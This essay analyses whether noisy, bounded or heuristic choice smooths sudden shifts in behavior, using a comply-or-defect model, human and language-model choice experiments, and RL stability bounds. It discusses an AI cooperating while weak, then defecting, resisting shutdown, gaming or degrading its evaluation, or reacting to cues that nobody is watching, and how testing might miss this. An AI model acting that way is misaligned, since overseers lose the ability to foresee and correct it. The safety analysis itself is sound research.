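# Whether stochastic, bounded and heuristic policies smooth out abrupt shifts in optimal behavior

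## The question: does behavior flip or shift gradually?

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a gambler, a chess program, or a language model working through a coding task. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each situation. Each action's *value* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. The simplest policy to describe always takes the action with the highest value, however small its lead. It is called the *argmax policy*, after the mathematical notation for this operation.

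An argmax policy always takes the action with the highest value, so it can change abruptly. As an agent's abilities grow or its circumstances change, the values of its actions usually drift by small amounts, but its behavior switches completely when a new action becomes the best. Real agents don't follow this ideal exactly, because people choose inconsistently, computers run out of time, and neural networks learn rules of thumb. Many people conclude that real behavior shifts gradually where ideal behavior would flip. The conclusion matters a lot in AI safety because in two well-known accounts of catastrophe, an AI's good behavior ends without notice, and a gradual change would give its overseers some warning.

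### A two-action example

Suppose an agent can either comply with its operators' wishes or defect from them. Let *c* stand for its capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the *payoff gap* be the value of defecting minus the value of complying:

gap = 10 × (*c* − 0.5)

The gap is −5 at *c* = 0, crosses zero at *c* = 0.5 and reaches +5 at *c* = 1. As *c* rises, the agent's opportunities change while its goals stay the same. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons such a gap might rise. A capable agent can take by force what a weaker one has to trade for, and it can resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals.

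An argmax policy complies at *c* = 0.499 and defects at *c* = 0.501. This switch may matter greatly to the operators, but both actions are worth the same to the agent at the crossing, so its expected reward bends there without jumping. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that as the reward changes, optimal values move continuously, but the best action can jump at a tie unless training adds a bonus for randomness.

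Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, treated these jumps as a technical problem long before anyone connected them with risk. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues noted that an arbitrarily small change in an action's estimated value can determine whether the agent chooses it, and that such jumps had made it hard to prove that the usual methods settle on any policy at all. They proposed adjusting the parameters of a random policy directly, so that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in what the agent does and in the situations it reaches.

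The standard random policy is the *softmax policy*, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value / temperature). The *temperature* is a number that sets how random the choice is. With two actions, the probability of defecting works out as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / temperature))

At a high temperature the agent picks both actions about equally often, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability that it picks the better one approaches 1. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example at temperature 1, where an agent picks an action worth two units less than the other about 14% as often. The same situation occurs in the running example at *c* = 0.3, where the agent defects in 12% of its choices.

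| Capability *c* | Payoff gap | Argmax policy | Softmax, temperature 1 | Softmax, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2 | never defects | 12% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.4 | −1 | never defects | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.45 | −0.5 | never defects | 38% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | always defects | 62% | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 1 | always defects | 73% | 99.995% |
| 0.7 | 2 | always defects | 88% | all but 2 in a billion |

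To put a number on how abrupt each column is, take the *log-odds* of defection, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For a softmax policy the log-odds equal the gap divided by the temperature, so they rise in a straight line as capability grows. A probability of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.197 and a probability of 90% to +2.197. The gap must therefore move by 4.39 times the temperature to take defection from rare to usual, and since the gap moves by 10 for each unit of capability,

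transition width = 4.39 × temperature / slope

With a slope of 10 the width is 0.44 at temperature 1, from *c* = 0.28 to *c* = 0.72. At temperature 0.1 it is 0.044, from 0.478 to 0.522, which most observers would call a flip. (Measuring from 15% to 85% would put 3.47 in place of 4.39 and change nothing else.)

The amount of smoothing depends on the ratio of the payoff gap to the temperature. An agent at temperature 1 whose payoffs rise ten times as steeply has the same narrow transition as the agent at temperature 0.1. The same agent can therefore be erratic in small matters and close to deterministic in large ones, where the payoff gaps are larger. *Entropy*, the usual measure of how spread out a policy's choices are, shows the same dependence. At *c* = 0.3, it is 0.53 bits at temperature 1 (the maximum for two actions is 1 bit) and practically zero at temperature 0.1.

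Randomness smooths a transition only if it depends on the gap in value between the actions. *Exploration and Exploitation* also describes a policy that acts at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the best action. With that share at 10%, the agent in the example still shifts abruptly at *c* = 0.5, from defecting 5% of the time just below it to 95% of the time just above it.

Maximizing does not always produce a jump, either. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent that divides a limited budget of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. Because each aspect has diminishing returns, the agent shifts its effort gradually even though it maximizes perfectly. For example, if returns follow a square root, making one of two equally rewarded aspects 10% more rewarding moves the effort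 from an even split to about 55–45. The flip in the running example depends on complying and defecting being all-or-nothing actions. That is plausible when defecting means disabling an off switch, and less plausible when it means cutting corners.

### Two pictures of good behavior ending suddenly

In an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario he calls the *treacherous turn*. While an AI is weak, it behaves cooperatively, and more so as it gets smarter. Its developers test it in a closed environment, see it behave well, and infer that smarter systems are safer. Once the AI is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to pursue its own values.

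Bostrom describes two routes to such a turn. One is strategic, with the AI behaving well so that it can strike later. The other requires no such plan. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best available method is to be helpful and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably, and it switches. The goal stays constant while a new option overtakes an old one, as in the two-action example. Wang and Huang offer an economic counterpart. They conjecture, with partial formal analysis, that beyond some threshold of capability, agents go from gaming their evaluation system to actively degrading it.

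Under a softmax policy, the warning developers get before the shift to defection shrinks in proportion to the temperature, just as the transition width does. If developers run 1,000 tests at each level of capability, they can expect to see a defection once its probability reaches one in a thousand. At temperature 1, they see about seven defections even at *c* = 0. At temperature 0.1, they can expect none until *c* = 0.43, and at temperature 0.01, none until *c* = 0.493.

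That calculation favors the smoothing claim because it assumes the payoff gap rises from the start. In Bostrom's story, cooperation improves with intelligence before it collapses, which suggests that the gap first falls, as a smarter agent sees more clearly what it loses by getting caught, and rises only later. A noisy agent facing that gap would defect less and less often for a while. Its behavior would change smoothly, but developers extrapolating from it would wrongly predict that defection would keep falling.

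Nate Soares's *sharp left turn* is a different idea, though people often mention the two together. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the conditions of its training, and that "in the same stroke" its good behavior will prove shallow and fail to carry over. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about almost anything, they did not start eating and mating to maximize their descendants, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that abilities carry over better than good behavior because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, while nothing comparable pulls the system's objectives toward the ones its designers intended. Good results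 on earlier tests, such as correct answers to moral dilemmas, would then give false confidence.

Others dispute that the shift would be sharp. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes Quintin Pope's argument that humans pulled away from other animals because they could pass on ideas at high bandwidth. Language models already take in human ideas that way, so Pope expects no second leap of the same kind. The review responds that for science to take off, people also had to judge which ideas hold together and build on the ones that survived, and that an AI that gained those abilities could move far beyond its training data.

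Noise in an agent's choices has little bearing on this dispute. In terms of the example, the sharp left turn that Soares describes is a jump in *c* itself, rather than a switch between two known options that the agent is weighing. If *c* jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent's defection rate rises from 12% to 88% even at temperature 1.

### Three versions of the smoothing claim

People who expect gradual change may have any of three mechanisms in mind, and these do not predict the same thing.

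The most familiar version is that choice is random, as in the softmax formula. Language models fit this version at least on the surface, since they normally draw each word from a probability distribution. But a language model's temperature setting acts on single words, whereas defection might take a plan of many steps. If a plan needs 20 steps in a row and each goes right with probability 0.89, the plan succeeds about 10% of the time. Raising the probability per step to 0.995 raises the plan's success rate to about 90%, so a small change in how often single steps succeed can be a large change in how often whole plans do.

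In another version, the agent's calculation is limited, so it tries to take the best action but misjudges the payoff gap. If its errors vary from one occasion to the next, its behavior again follows a smooth curve, which is exactly the softmax curve for one particular distribution of errors. If the agent makes the same error every time, its behavior still flips abruptly, but at a different point. For example, an agent that always underrates defection by one unit flips at *c* = 0.6 instead of *c* = 0.5. In a crowd of agents with different fixed errors, the share that defects rises gradually even though each agent flips abruptly, so a smooth average is weak evidence about any individual. This kind of smoothing is also the most likely to shrink as agents improve. An agent that averages 100 independent estimates of the gap cuts both its typical error and the width of the transition tenfold.

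The last version is that trained networks do not maximize anything, but learn *heuristics*, rules of thumb that work in familiar situations without calculating what is best. An agent with the rule "do what the operator asks" never computes the payoff gap, so its behavior may not change when *c* passes 0.5. While the rule holds, this is better than a gradual shift. But it gives no assurance about how the rule would eventually fail, and Soares's analogy is about this kind of agent, since hunger is also a heuristic.

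Wang and Huang have a partial answer to the heuristics version. Their model needs only that an agent behaves *as if* it maximized something, which is how economists usually defend models of human choice. They add that one can test this by checking whether an agent's choices stay consistent with each other as its budget and the prices it faces vary. With enough training on reward, an agent that relies on a bundle of heuristics might pass such a test in familiar conditions. The as-if defense doesn't establish that it would also pass in unfamiliar conditions, which is what matters for a sudden turn.

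### Two counterclaims

Even if today's agents are noisy, the noise may not last, because reinforcement learning tends to remove it. A network that learns a softmax policy directly applies the softmax to preference scores that training can adjust freely, not to the true values of the actions. Where one action is best, training keeps raising its score relative to the others, with no natural stopping point, and the policy approaches an argmax policy. Randomness can persist where the best strategy is itself random, as in poker, where a player who never bluffs is easy to beat. Designers can also reward randomness for its own sake.

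A falling temperature narrows the transition and, worse, can make the agent look safer as the transition approaches. Suppose training takes the agent from *c* = 0 to *c* = 0.4 and cuts its temperature from 1 to 0.1. Its defection rate drops from 0.7% to 0.005%, roughly 150-fold, which looks like successful safety training. But the payoff gap has moved most of the way toward defection, and at *c* = 0.6 the agent defects almost every time.

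The other counterclaim is that smoothing may not help much even if it lasts. Bad behavior can increase gradually and still become dominant. At temperature 1, the agent defects in 99.3% of its choices by *c* = 1. Smoothing gives people time to respond, but that helps only if someone is measuring the behavior and is prepared to act on the result. Smoothing also makes the first defections happen earlier. At *c* = 0, the argmax agent never defects, while the softmax agent at temperature 1 defects in about seven of every thousand decisions. An early defection is a useful warning if it only means flattering a user, but if it means doing something irreversible, it may itself be the disaster.

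### Four quantities to measure against

Whether a shift in behavior is gradual or abrupt depends on which quantity is on the horizontal axis. At least four quantities can go there, and the same agent's behavior can change smoothly with one and abruptly with another.

The two-action example varies *payoffs or capability*. Theoretical results mostly concern this axis, because the argmax flips along it. Experimenters can vary payoffs directly, for instance by changing the sums of money in a bet, but capability is much harder to adjust gradually.

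Developers see change over *training time* as they build a single model. Even a policy that responds smoothly to capability will change abruptly during training if capability increases in bursts. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports an agent whose policy stays stable for long stretches and then changes abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that a capability can emerge suddenly in behavior while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. It warns that tests of a half-trained model therefore offer limited assurance about the finished one.

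The public sees *successive models*, so the spacing between releases matters as much as the shape of the curve. If models are released at *c* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5 and the temperature is 0.1, a thousand tests of the older model would most likely find no defection, while the newer one would defect half the time. A smooth transition between those two points doesn't help if nobody builds or tests a model there.

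Finally, one can hold the model fixed and vary its inputs. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tests interactive agents on increasingly large and interdependent tasks to find the boundary at which the agents stop succeeding. Safety testers also vary inputs, often unintentionally. The payoff gap depends on whether defection would succeed, so a message suggesting that nobody is watching can push a fixed model past its threshold in a single step. A developer who has established that behavior changes slowly between training checkpoints still doesn't know how it will change in response to such a message.

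## People and language models choosing between bets and playing games

Researchers measured curves like the softmax curve in people long before they measured them in machines. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered small bets for real money to Harvard students and members of the Massachusetts National Guard. An experimenter showed a hand of poker dice. A player who took the bet rolled five dice, won a stated prize if the roll beat the hand, and lost 5 cents if it didn't. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize and repeated each offer many times over several weeks, so they could count how often the same person accepted the same bet.

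The theory behind the experiment, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, describes an argmax chooser, who refuses every prize below some amount and accepts every prize above it. The experiment's best-known curve comes from a single player facing the hand 5-5-2-2-1, and it has no such step. He almost always refused prizes of around 7 cents, accepted about half the time when the prize was between 10 and 11 cents, and almost always accepted 16 cents. A roll beats that hand about one time in three, so the bet breaks even at a prize of 10 cents. His halfway point was close to where a calculating gambler would switch, but getting from "no" to "yes" took him several cents. (In terms of the payoff gap the transition is narrower than it sounds, because each extra cent of prize adds only a third of a cent to the bet's average value.)

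The curve comes from one person, so its gentle slope can't come from averaging over people with different fixed thresholds. But if his threshold drifted from week to week, pooling the sessions could have produced the same slope even if he switched sharply within every session.

### Where the noise might come from

The usual explanation for such curves is *random utility*. R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) starts from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that every option has a fixed weight and that people pick each option with probability proportional to its weight. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974) derives the same rule by assuming that a person always takes the option that looks best, but that their valuation of each option shifts a little from one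 occasion to the next. If those shifts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The softmax formula then gives the exact chance of picking the better option, with the size of the shifts as the temperature.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this formula can be read in two ways. Either the agent sometimes makes mistakes, or it always chooses the option with the highest value, which depends partly on something the observer can't see. On the second reading, the smoothness comes from the observer not knowing the hidden factor, and someone who learned it would see sharp switches again.

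The Gumbel distribution is also used more for convenience than because of evidence. In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2018) object that choice theorists adopted it because it yields the softmax rule and never justified it from axioms. The choice of distribution has little effect on the middle of the curve but a large effect on early warnings. If a softmax curve and a curve based on Gaussian noise have the same transition width, then at the point where the softmax agent takes the rare action once in 1,000 decisions, the Gaussian agent takes it about once in 36,000.

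Wolpert and colleagues justify the softmax rule differently. Among all policies that achieve a given average payoff, it has the highest entropy. If precise, low-entropy policies take more computation, the softmax policy reaches the agent's target payoff with the least computation.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay developed a related idea in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). Their chooser doesn't know what the options are worth and has to pay to find out. The price is λ for each unit by which looking into the matter reduces uncertainty. The best way to choose under that cost is

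probability of option *i* = *P*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ *P*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/λ)

where *v*ᵢ is the option's actual value and *P*ᵢ is how often the person picks it on average over all the situations that might come up. When the options look alike beforehand, the *P*s are equal and cancel, which leaves the softmax rule with the price of information as its temperature. When they don't look alike, the *P*s shift the curve sideways without changing its width.

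The *P*s are themselves part of the solution, however, and some of them can be exactly zero. Suppose a safe option is worth 0, while a risky one is worth +1 with probability *q* and −1 otherwise, and let λ be 1. The best *P* for the risky option is zero until *q* reaches 27%. The person takes the risky option 7% of the time at *q* = 30%, half the time at 50%, and always from 73% upward, without gathering any information first. This probability never jumps, but its slope changes abruptly at 27% and 73%. A softmax agent always has some probability of choosing the worse option, so enough testing will eventually reveal that choice. An inattentive agent never takes the risky option when *q* is below 27%, so a tester would see the same behavior at *q* = 5% as at *q* = 26%.

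When information is easier to acquire, choices switch more sharply as the options' actual values change, just as they do at a lower temperature. But the person also starts considering the risky option earlier, at *q* = 12% when λ is 0.5. So whether a better-informed person has a narrower or a wider transition depends on whether the observer varies the true payoffs or the person's prior expectations.

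### Games in which the other player is noisy too

In McFadden's model, the options have values of their own, as Harré notes when comparing these models in *Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets* (2018). In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. Economists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey replaced the best reply with a noisy one. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses actions by applying a softmax or similar rule to their expected payoffs, which take the other players' noise into account. Each player's probabilities depend on all the others', so one has to solve for them together. A solution always exists, and sometimes there are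 several. As the temperature approaches zero, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

In the traveler's dilemma, two travelers lose identical items, and each claims compensation without knowing the other's claim. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds a reward for the traveler who made it and deducts a penalty of the same size from the other. *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999), by Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt, reports an experiment in which claims could be anywhere from 80 to 200 cents. If both players claim 200 and the penalty is 5 cents, either could get 204 by claiming 199 instead. The same logic applies at 199, at 198, and so on down to 80, so both claiming 80 is the only Nash equilibrium. This holds for any penalty above one cent, so the standard prediction is the same for small and large penalties.

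The players didn't ignore it. Each group of about ten students played ten rounds at one penalty level, and by the last rounds their average claims were roughly these:

| Penalty and reward (cents) | Nash prediction | Average claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 195 |
| 10 | 80 | 186 |
| 20 | 80 | 119 |
| 25 | 80 | 138 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 |

Capra and colleagues fitted a quantal response equilibrium to these claims, with a temperature of about 8.3 cents. To see why the model works, suppose everyone else claims 80. A player who claims more then loses the penalty, however much more they claim. With a penalty of 5 cents, that loss is smaller than the temperature, and there are 120 higher claims to choose from, so a softmax player claims more than 80 about 98% of the time. Once many players do so, high claims become reasonable replies, and claims rise across the group. With a penalty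 of 80 cents, a softmax player claims more than 80 less than 1% of the time, so claims never start to rise. The temperature is the same in both cases, and only its ratio to the payoff gap differs.

In one respect, this experiment supports the view that real behavior is less smooth than theory predicts, although people often cite it as evidence of the opposite. Argmax players claim 80 cents at every penalty, so their behavior has no transition as the penalty rises. Noise created a fairly steep one, with more than half of the total fall in claims coming between penalties of 10 and 20 cents. The steepness is uncertain because each penalty had a different group, which probably also explains the reversal between 20 and 25 cents. At the smallest penalty, noise of about 8 cents moved the average claim by 115 cents, far more than the size of the noise itself.

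### A noisy game that jumps

In the traveler's dilemma, play shifts smoothly between extremes. In other noisy games it jumps, because of feedback between the players. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) gives an example with two players who each have two actions. If both pick their first action, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 2. If both pick their second, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 4. Otherwise, both get nothing.

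Let *x* be the probability that player 1 picks the first action, and *y* the same for player 2. Player 1's payoff gap in favor of the first action is 10*y* − 5(1 − *y*), and player 2's is 2*x* − 4(1 − *x*). Yang and colleagues fix player 2's temperature at 2, so a quantal response equilibrium has to satisfy both

*x* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(15*y* − 5)/*T*)) and *y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6*x* − 4)/2))

where *T* is player 1's temperature. At *T* = 1, one solution has both players mostly on their second action, with *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.14. Now raise *T* slowly, let the players settle after each step, and then lower it again. Solving the two equations along the way gives:

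| Player 1's temperature | *x* on the way up | *x* on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 99.7% |
| 1.2 | 9% | 99.3% |
| 1.4 | 16% | 98.5% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 97.9% |
| 1.52 | 98% | 98% |

As the temperature rises, *x* increases gradually to about 26%. At a temperature of 1.51, that equilibrium disappears, and the only one left is at 98%. Lowering the temperature to its starting point doesn't restore the old behavior, because the new equilibrium continues to exist. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*.

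As player 1 gets noisier, it chooses the first action by accident more often. Player 2 responds by choosing it more often, which makes it more attractive to player 1, and so on. At *T* = 1, each round of this feedback is about a quarter the size of the one before, so it dies out. By *T* = 1.51, each round is as large as the last, so the players' behavior is no longer stable.

An argmax policy jumps when actions tie. In *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019) expect such jumps throughout economics because economics studies optimization. The jump in the noisy game happens without a tie. Just before it, player 1's second action is still ahead by 1.6, which is more than the temperature. The jump was triggered by added randomness, which should have made behavior smoother.

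A change in payoffs can have the same effect, since only the ratio of payoff to temperature matters. A 34% tax on player 1's payoffs at *T* = 1 would also remove the old equilibrium. Wolpert and colleagues show that, in a similar game, a society could gradually impose and then gradually withdraw such taxes, leaving both players better off than before. They also warn that a small disturbance can push players away from their equilibrium if they are near a point where it disappears, and that the players don't return when the disturbance ends.

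Enough noise does restore smoothness. In another coordination game that Yang and colleagues plot, several equilibria coexist only below a temperature of 6. Above that temperature there is only one equilibrium, and play follows it without jumping. The smoothing claim therefore holds for groups whose noise is large compared with how strongly their members respond to one another. If agents become less noisy as they improve, groups of them could move into the range where jumps are possible, even if each member still responds smoothly to its own payoffs. These results come from calculations that assume players adjust slowly and learn only from past payoffs. People who can talk to each other might coordinate to leave a bad equilibrium or to enter one.

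### Do language models choose more consistently as they grow?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. The researchers asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using 500 short descriptions such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each pair to a model repeatedly, in both orders, and fitted a random utility model with Gaussian noise to the answers. In the fitted model, the probability of preferring one outcome depends on the difference between the two outcomes' average utilities, divided by their combined spread.

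On each measure, larger models looked more like consistent maximizers. Their preferences were stronger, with fewer near-even splits. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better, and their utility for a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

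Some of the apparent indecision of small models could come from a fixed tendency to pick whichever outcome comes first. A model that always did this would split evenly between the outcomes once researchers averaged over both orders, even though its choices were not random. The stronger preferences therefore don't necessarily reflect a falling temperature.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a striking case of it in newer models. His game is a variant of matching pennies in which one player, called Row, wins by matching the opponent's choice. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action, "Top", from 2 to 4 to 8 times a base amount. In equilibrium, Row should still pick Top half the time at every prize level, because Row's mix has to make the opponent's two choices equally good, and the opponent's prizes haven't changed. But in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt,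 96% of people chose Top at the highest prize.

When Google's Gemma 4 had to answer immediately, with a base prize of $100, it chose Top 50%, 50% and 92% of the time at the three prize levels. It behaved like an agent with a fixed bias, which switches late but sharply, rather than a noisy agent, which responds gradually to a larger prize. Foster used 12 versions of the prompt, which differed only in the letters and order of the options. Replies to the same version hardly varied, even at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves a model's word probabilities unchanged. At the two lower prizes, Gemma chose Top in all 40 replies to each version that listed it first and in no replies to the versions that listed it second. At the highest prize, the rate rose from 0% to between 90% and 100% in five of the six versions that listed Top second.

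Other models' choices varied more. At the middle prize, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, also answering immediately, chose Top between 45% and 93% of the time, depending on which of the 12 versions it was given. Letting the models reason first removed most of this variation. All six models that Foster tested with reasoning, including recent small ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, chose Top in at least 95% of replies at the highest prize.

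Foster also gave the models an easier task, which was to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. When reasoning was on and the probabilities were unequal, Gemma and Qwen each gave 3,840 replies and chose the likelier letter every time. Nvidia's Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times when it answered immediately and 46 times when it reasoned. A reasoning model samples hundreds of words at random before it answers, but evidently most of those random sequences lead to the same answer.

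### Fitting a temperature to a model

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) comes closest to measuring the quantity that the smoothing claim depends on. The researchers asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. A language model computes a score for every possible next word and samples from a softmax over the scores, so McFadden's formula describes how the model actually chooses. For models with public weights, the researchers could read the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices.

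The sampling temperature was 1 for every model, but their *effective* temperatures differed, because a given difference in value moves some models' scores much further than others'. Buchanan and Foster estimate this sensitivity, κ, as the change in log-odds for each percentage point of expected return, after allowing for the model's dislike of risk. Dividing 4.39 by κ gives the transition width in percentage points of return:

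| Smaller or older model | Width | Larger or newer model | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 113 | Llama 3.1 70B | 27 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14 | Qwen 3 14B | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 | Gemma 4 31B | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | GPT-4o | 12 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 11 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 15 |

The portfolios' returns ranged only from 2% to 18%, which was too narrow a range for returns alone to make the smallest Llama model decisive. Gemma 4 went from rarely to usually preferring a portfolio within a three-percentage-point increase in its return. The larger model has the narrower transition in the three families with public weights, while the smaller model does in the two proprietary pairs, although the difference between the OpenAI models is within the margin of error.

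The Claude result is too large to be chance, but noise may not explain it. When the two portfolios were identical, Sonnet picked the same position almost every time. The curve fitted to the proprietary models has no term for such a habit, so choices that follow position instead of value make it look flatter. The assumed form of risk aversion also fits Sonnet worse than it fits any other model. A low κ can therefore mean that a model chooses randomly, or that it chooses predictably by a rule the researchers didn't include.

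Results from simple gambles are less ambiguous. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 73% and 21%, and GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time when it was worth less. The five consistent models were mostly newer than the other four, but those four included Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable model, at 84% and 11%.

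Comparing models with people is harder, because a fitted temperature depends on which payoff gap the researchers use. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four models play all 144 basic types of two-player, two-action games, and calculated each payoff gap as if the opponent chose at random. The choices of two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1 depended on this gap about twice as strongly as people's did. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS made the most deterministic choices of the four, but its sensitivity to the gap was in the human range, which would suggest a noisier player. Its choices fit a player who thinks a step further about what the opponent will do, and the gap against a random opponent is the wrong measure for such a player.

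Researchers also cannot infer the effective temperature from the sampling setting. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) varied the sampling temperature of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, judging insurance claims and betting on urns with partly unknown contents. Changing the temperature systematically affected how closely choices followed expected utility in two of the four combinations of model and task, but the results did not support an effect in the other two.

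Present evidence suggests that effective temperature usually falls as capability rises. Models tend to choose more consistently when they are larger, newer or use reasoning, and position bias may explain the clearest exception. However, Ferraz and colleagues cite a broad evaluation by Bini and colleagues (2026) in which newer or larger models were more rational in forming beliefs but less rational on tasks about preferences. All of these studies compare different models on hypothetical stakes. Testing the smoothing claim requires following a single model through training while holding the payoffs fixed, which none of them does.

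Payoffs may also be the wrong basis for a fitted curve for some models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a bluffing game and compared several ways of predicting their choices. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own constant rate worked at least as well as every equilibrium they tried, including quantal response equilibria. When they reworded the game's instructions, Claude Haiku continued to bluff about 59% of the time, but GPT-4o mini went from 8% to around 65%. A temperature fitted to GPT-4o mini's choices under the first wording would not have predicted that change.

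## Agents rewarded for keeping their choices random

The people and language models in these experiments were already noisy, and researchers could only measure how noisy. The designer of a reinforcement learning system can also add noise on purpose through *entropy regularization*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. At every step, the agent receives the usual reward plus the temperature times the entropy of its policy. The smoothing claim has its strongest mathematical support here. With the reward itself now on the horizontal axis, Xu proves a limit on how far a small change in reward can move such an agent's policy.

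### Why values change smoothly while the best action jumps

An agent that acts over many steps usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the total is 1/(1 − discount factor), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

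Suppose an agent must choose between two roads that each give a reward of 1 per step forever. With a discount of 0.9, each road is worth 10. Raising the right-hand road's reward by 0.001 per step makes it worth 10.01. A change of that size can't have a larger effect, because if no reward changes by more than 0.001, no discounted sum of rewards changes by more than 0.001 × 10. Choosing the best of several sums doesn't add to the change, since the maximum of a set of numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any of them. Xu extends this argument to all of the agent's later choices and concludes that optimal values change by at most the largest reward change divided by (1 − discount).

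As in the two-action example, an argmax agent switches completely from the left-hand road to the right-hand one, however small the raise. Xu shows that an arbitrarily small change in rewards can break any tie this way. To prove it, Xu adds a tiny amount to one of the tied values, then solves for the rewards that would produce the new values. Such rewards always exist, and they differ from the original ones by less than twice the amount added. The switch is still abrupt if the agent chooses evenly among tied actions. With ten tied actions, its policy goes from 10% on each to 100% on one.

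Away from ties, small changes in reward don't change an argmax policy. If the best action leads by 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, that action stays the best even when every reward changes by up to 0.049, while a softmax agent's action probabilities would shift a little. How much the jumps matter in practice therefore depends on how common ties are. Xu argues that they are very common in language models that learn from pass/fail rewards, since every text that ends in the right answer earns the same reward, whether its reasoning is sound, padded or made up afterwards.

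### What the bonus guarantees

With the bonus, the best policy is a softmax over the actions' values, which now include future bonuses. In the worst case at the fork, the pay on one road rises by 0.001 and the pay on the other falls by 0.001. At a discount factor of 0.9, each value changes by 0.01, so the payoff gap changes by 0.02. A softmax curve is steepest at 50%, where the probability changes by a quarter of the change in the gap divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, the probability of taking either road therefore changes by at most about 0.005.

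Xu proves the same limit for any number of actions and any pattern of later choices:

policy change ≤ reward change / (2 × temperature × (1 − discount))

The policy change here is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 to 1, and with two actions it is simply the change in the probability of either one. For a reward change of 0.001, the limit works out as follows:

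| Temperature | Discount factor | Xu's limit | Worst case at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 5 (no limit) | 0.9999 |

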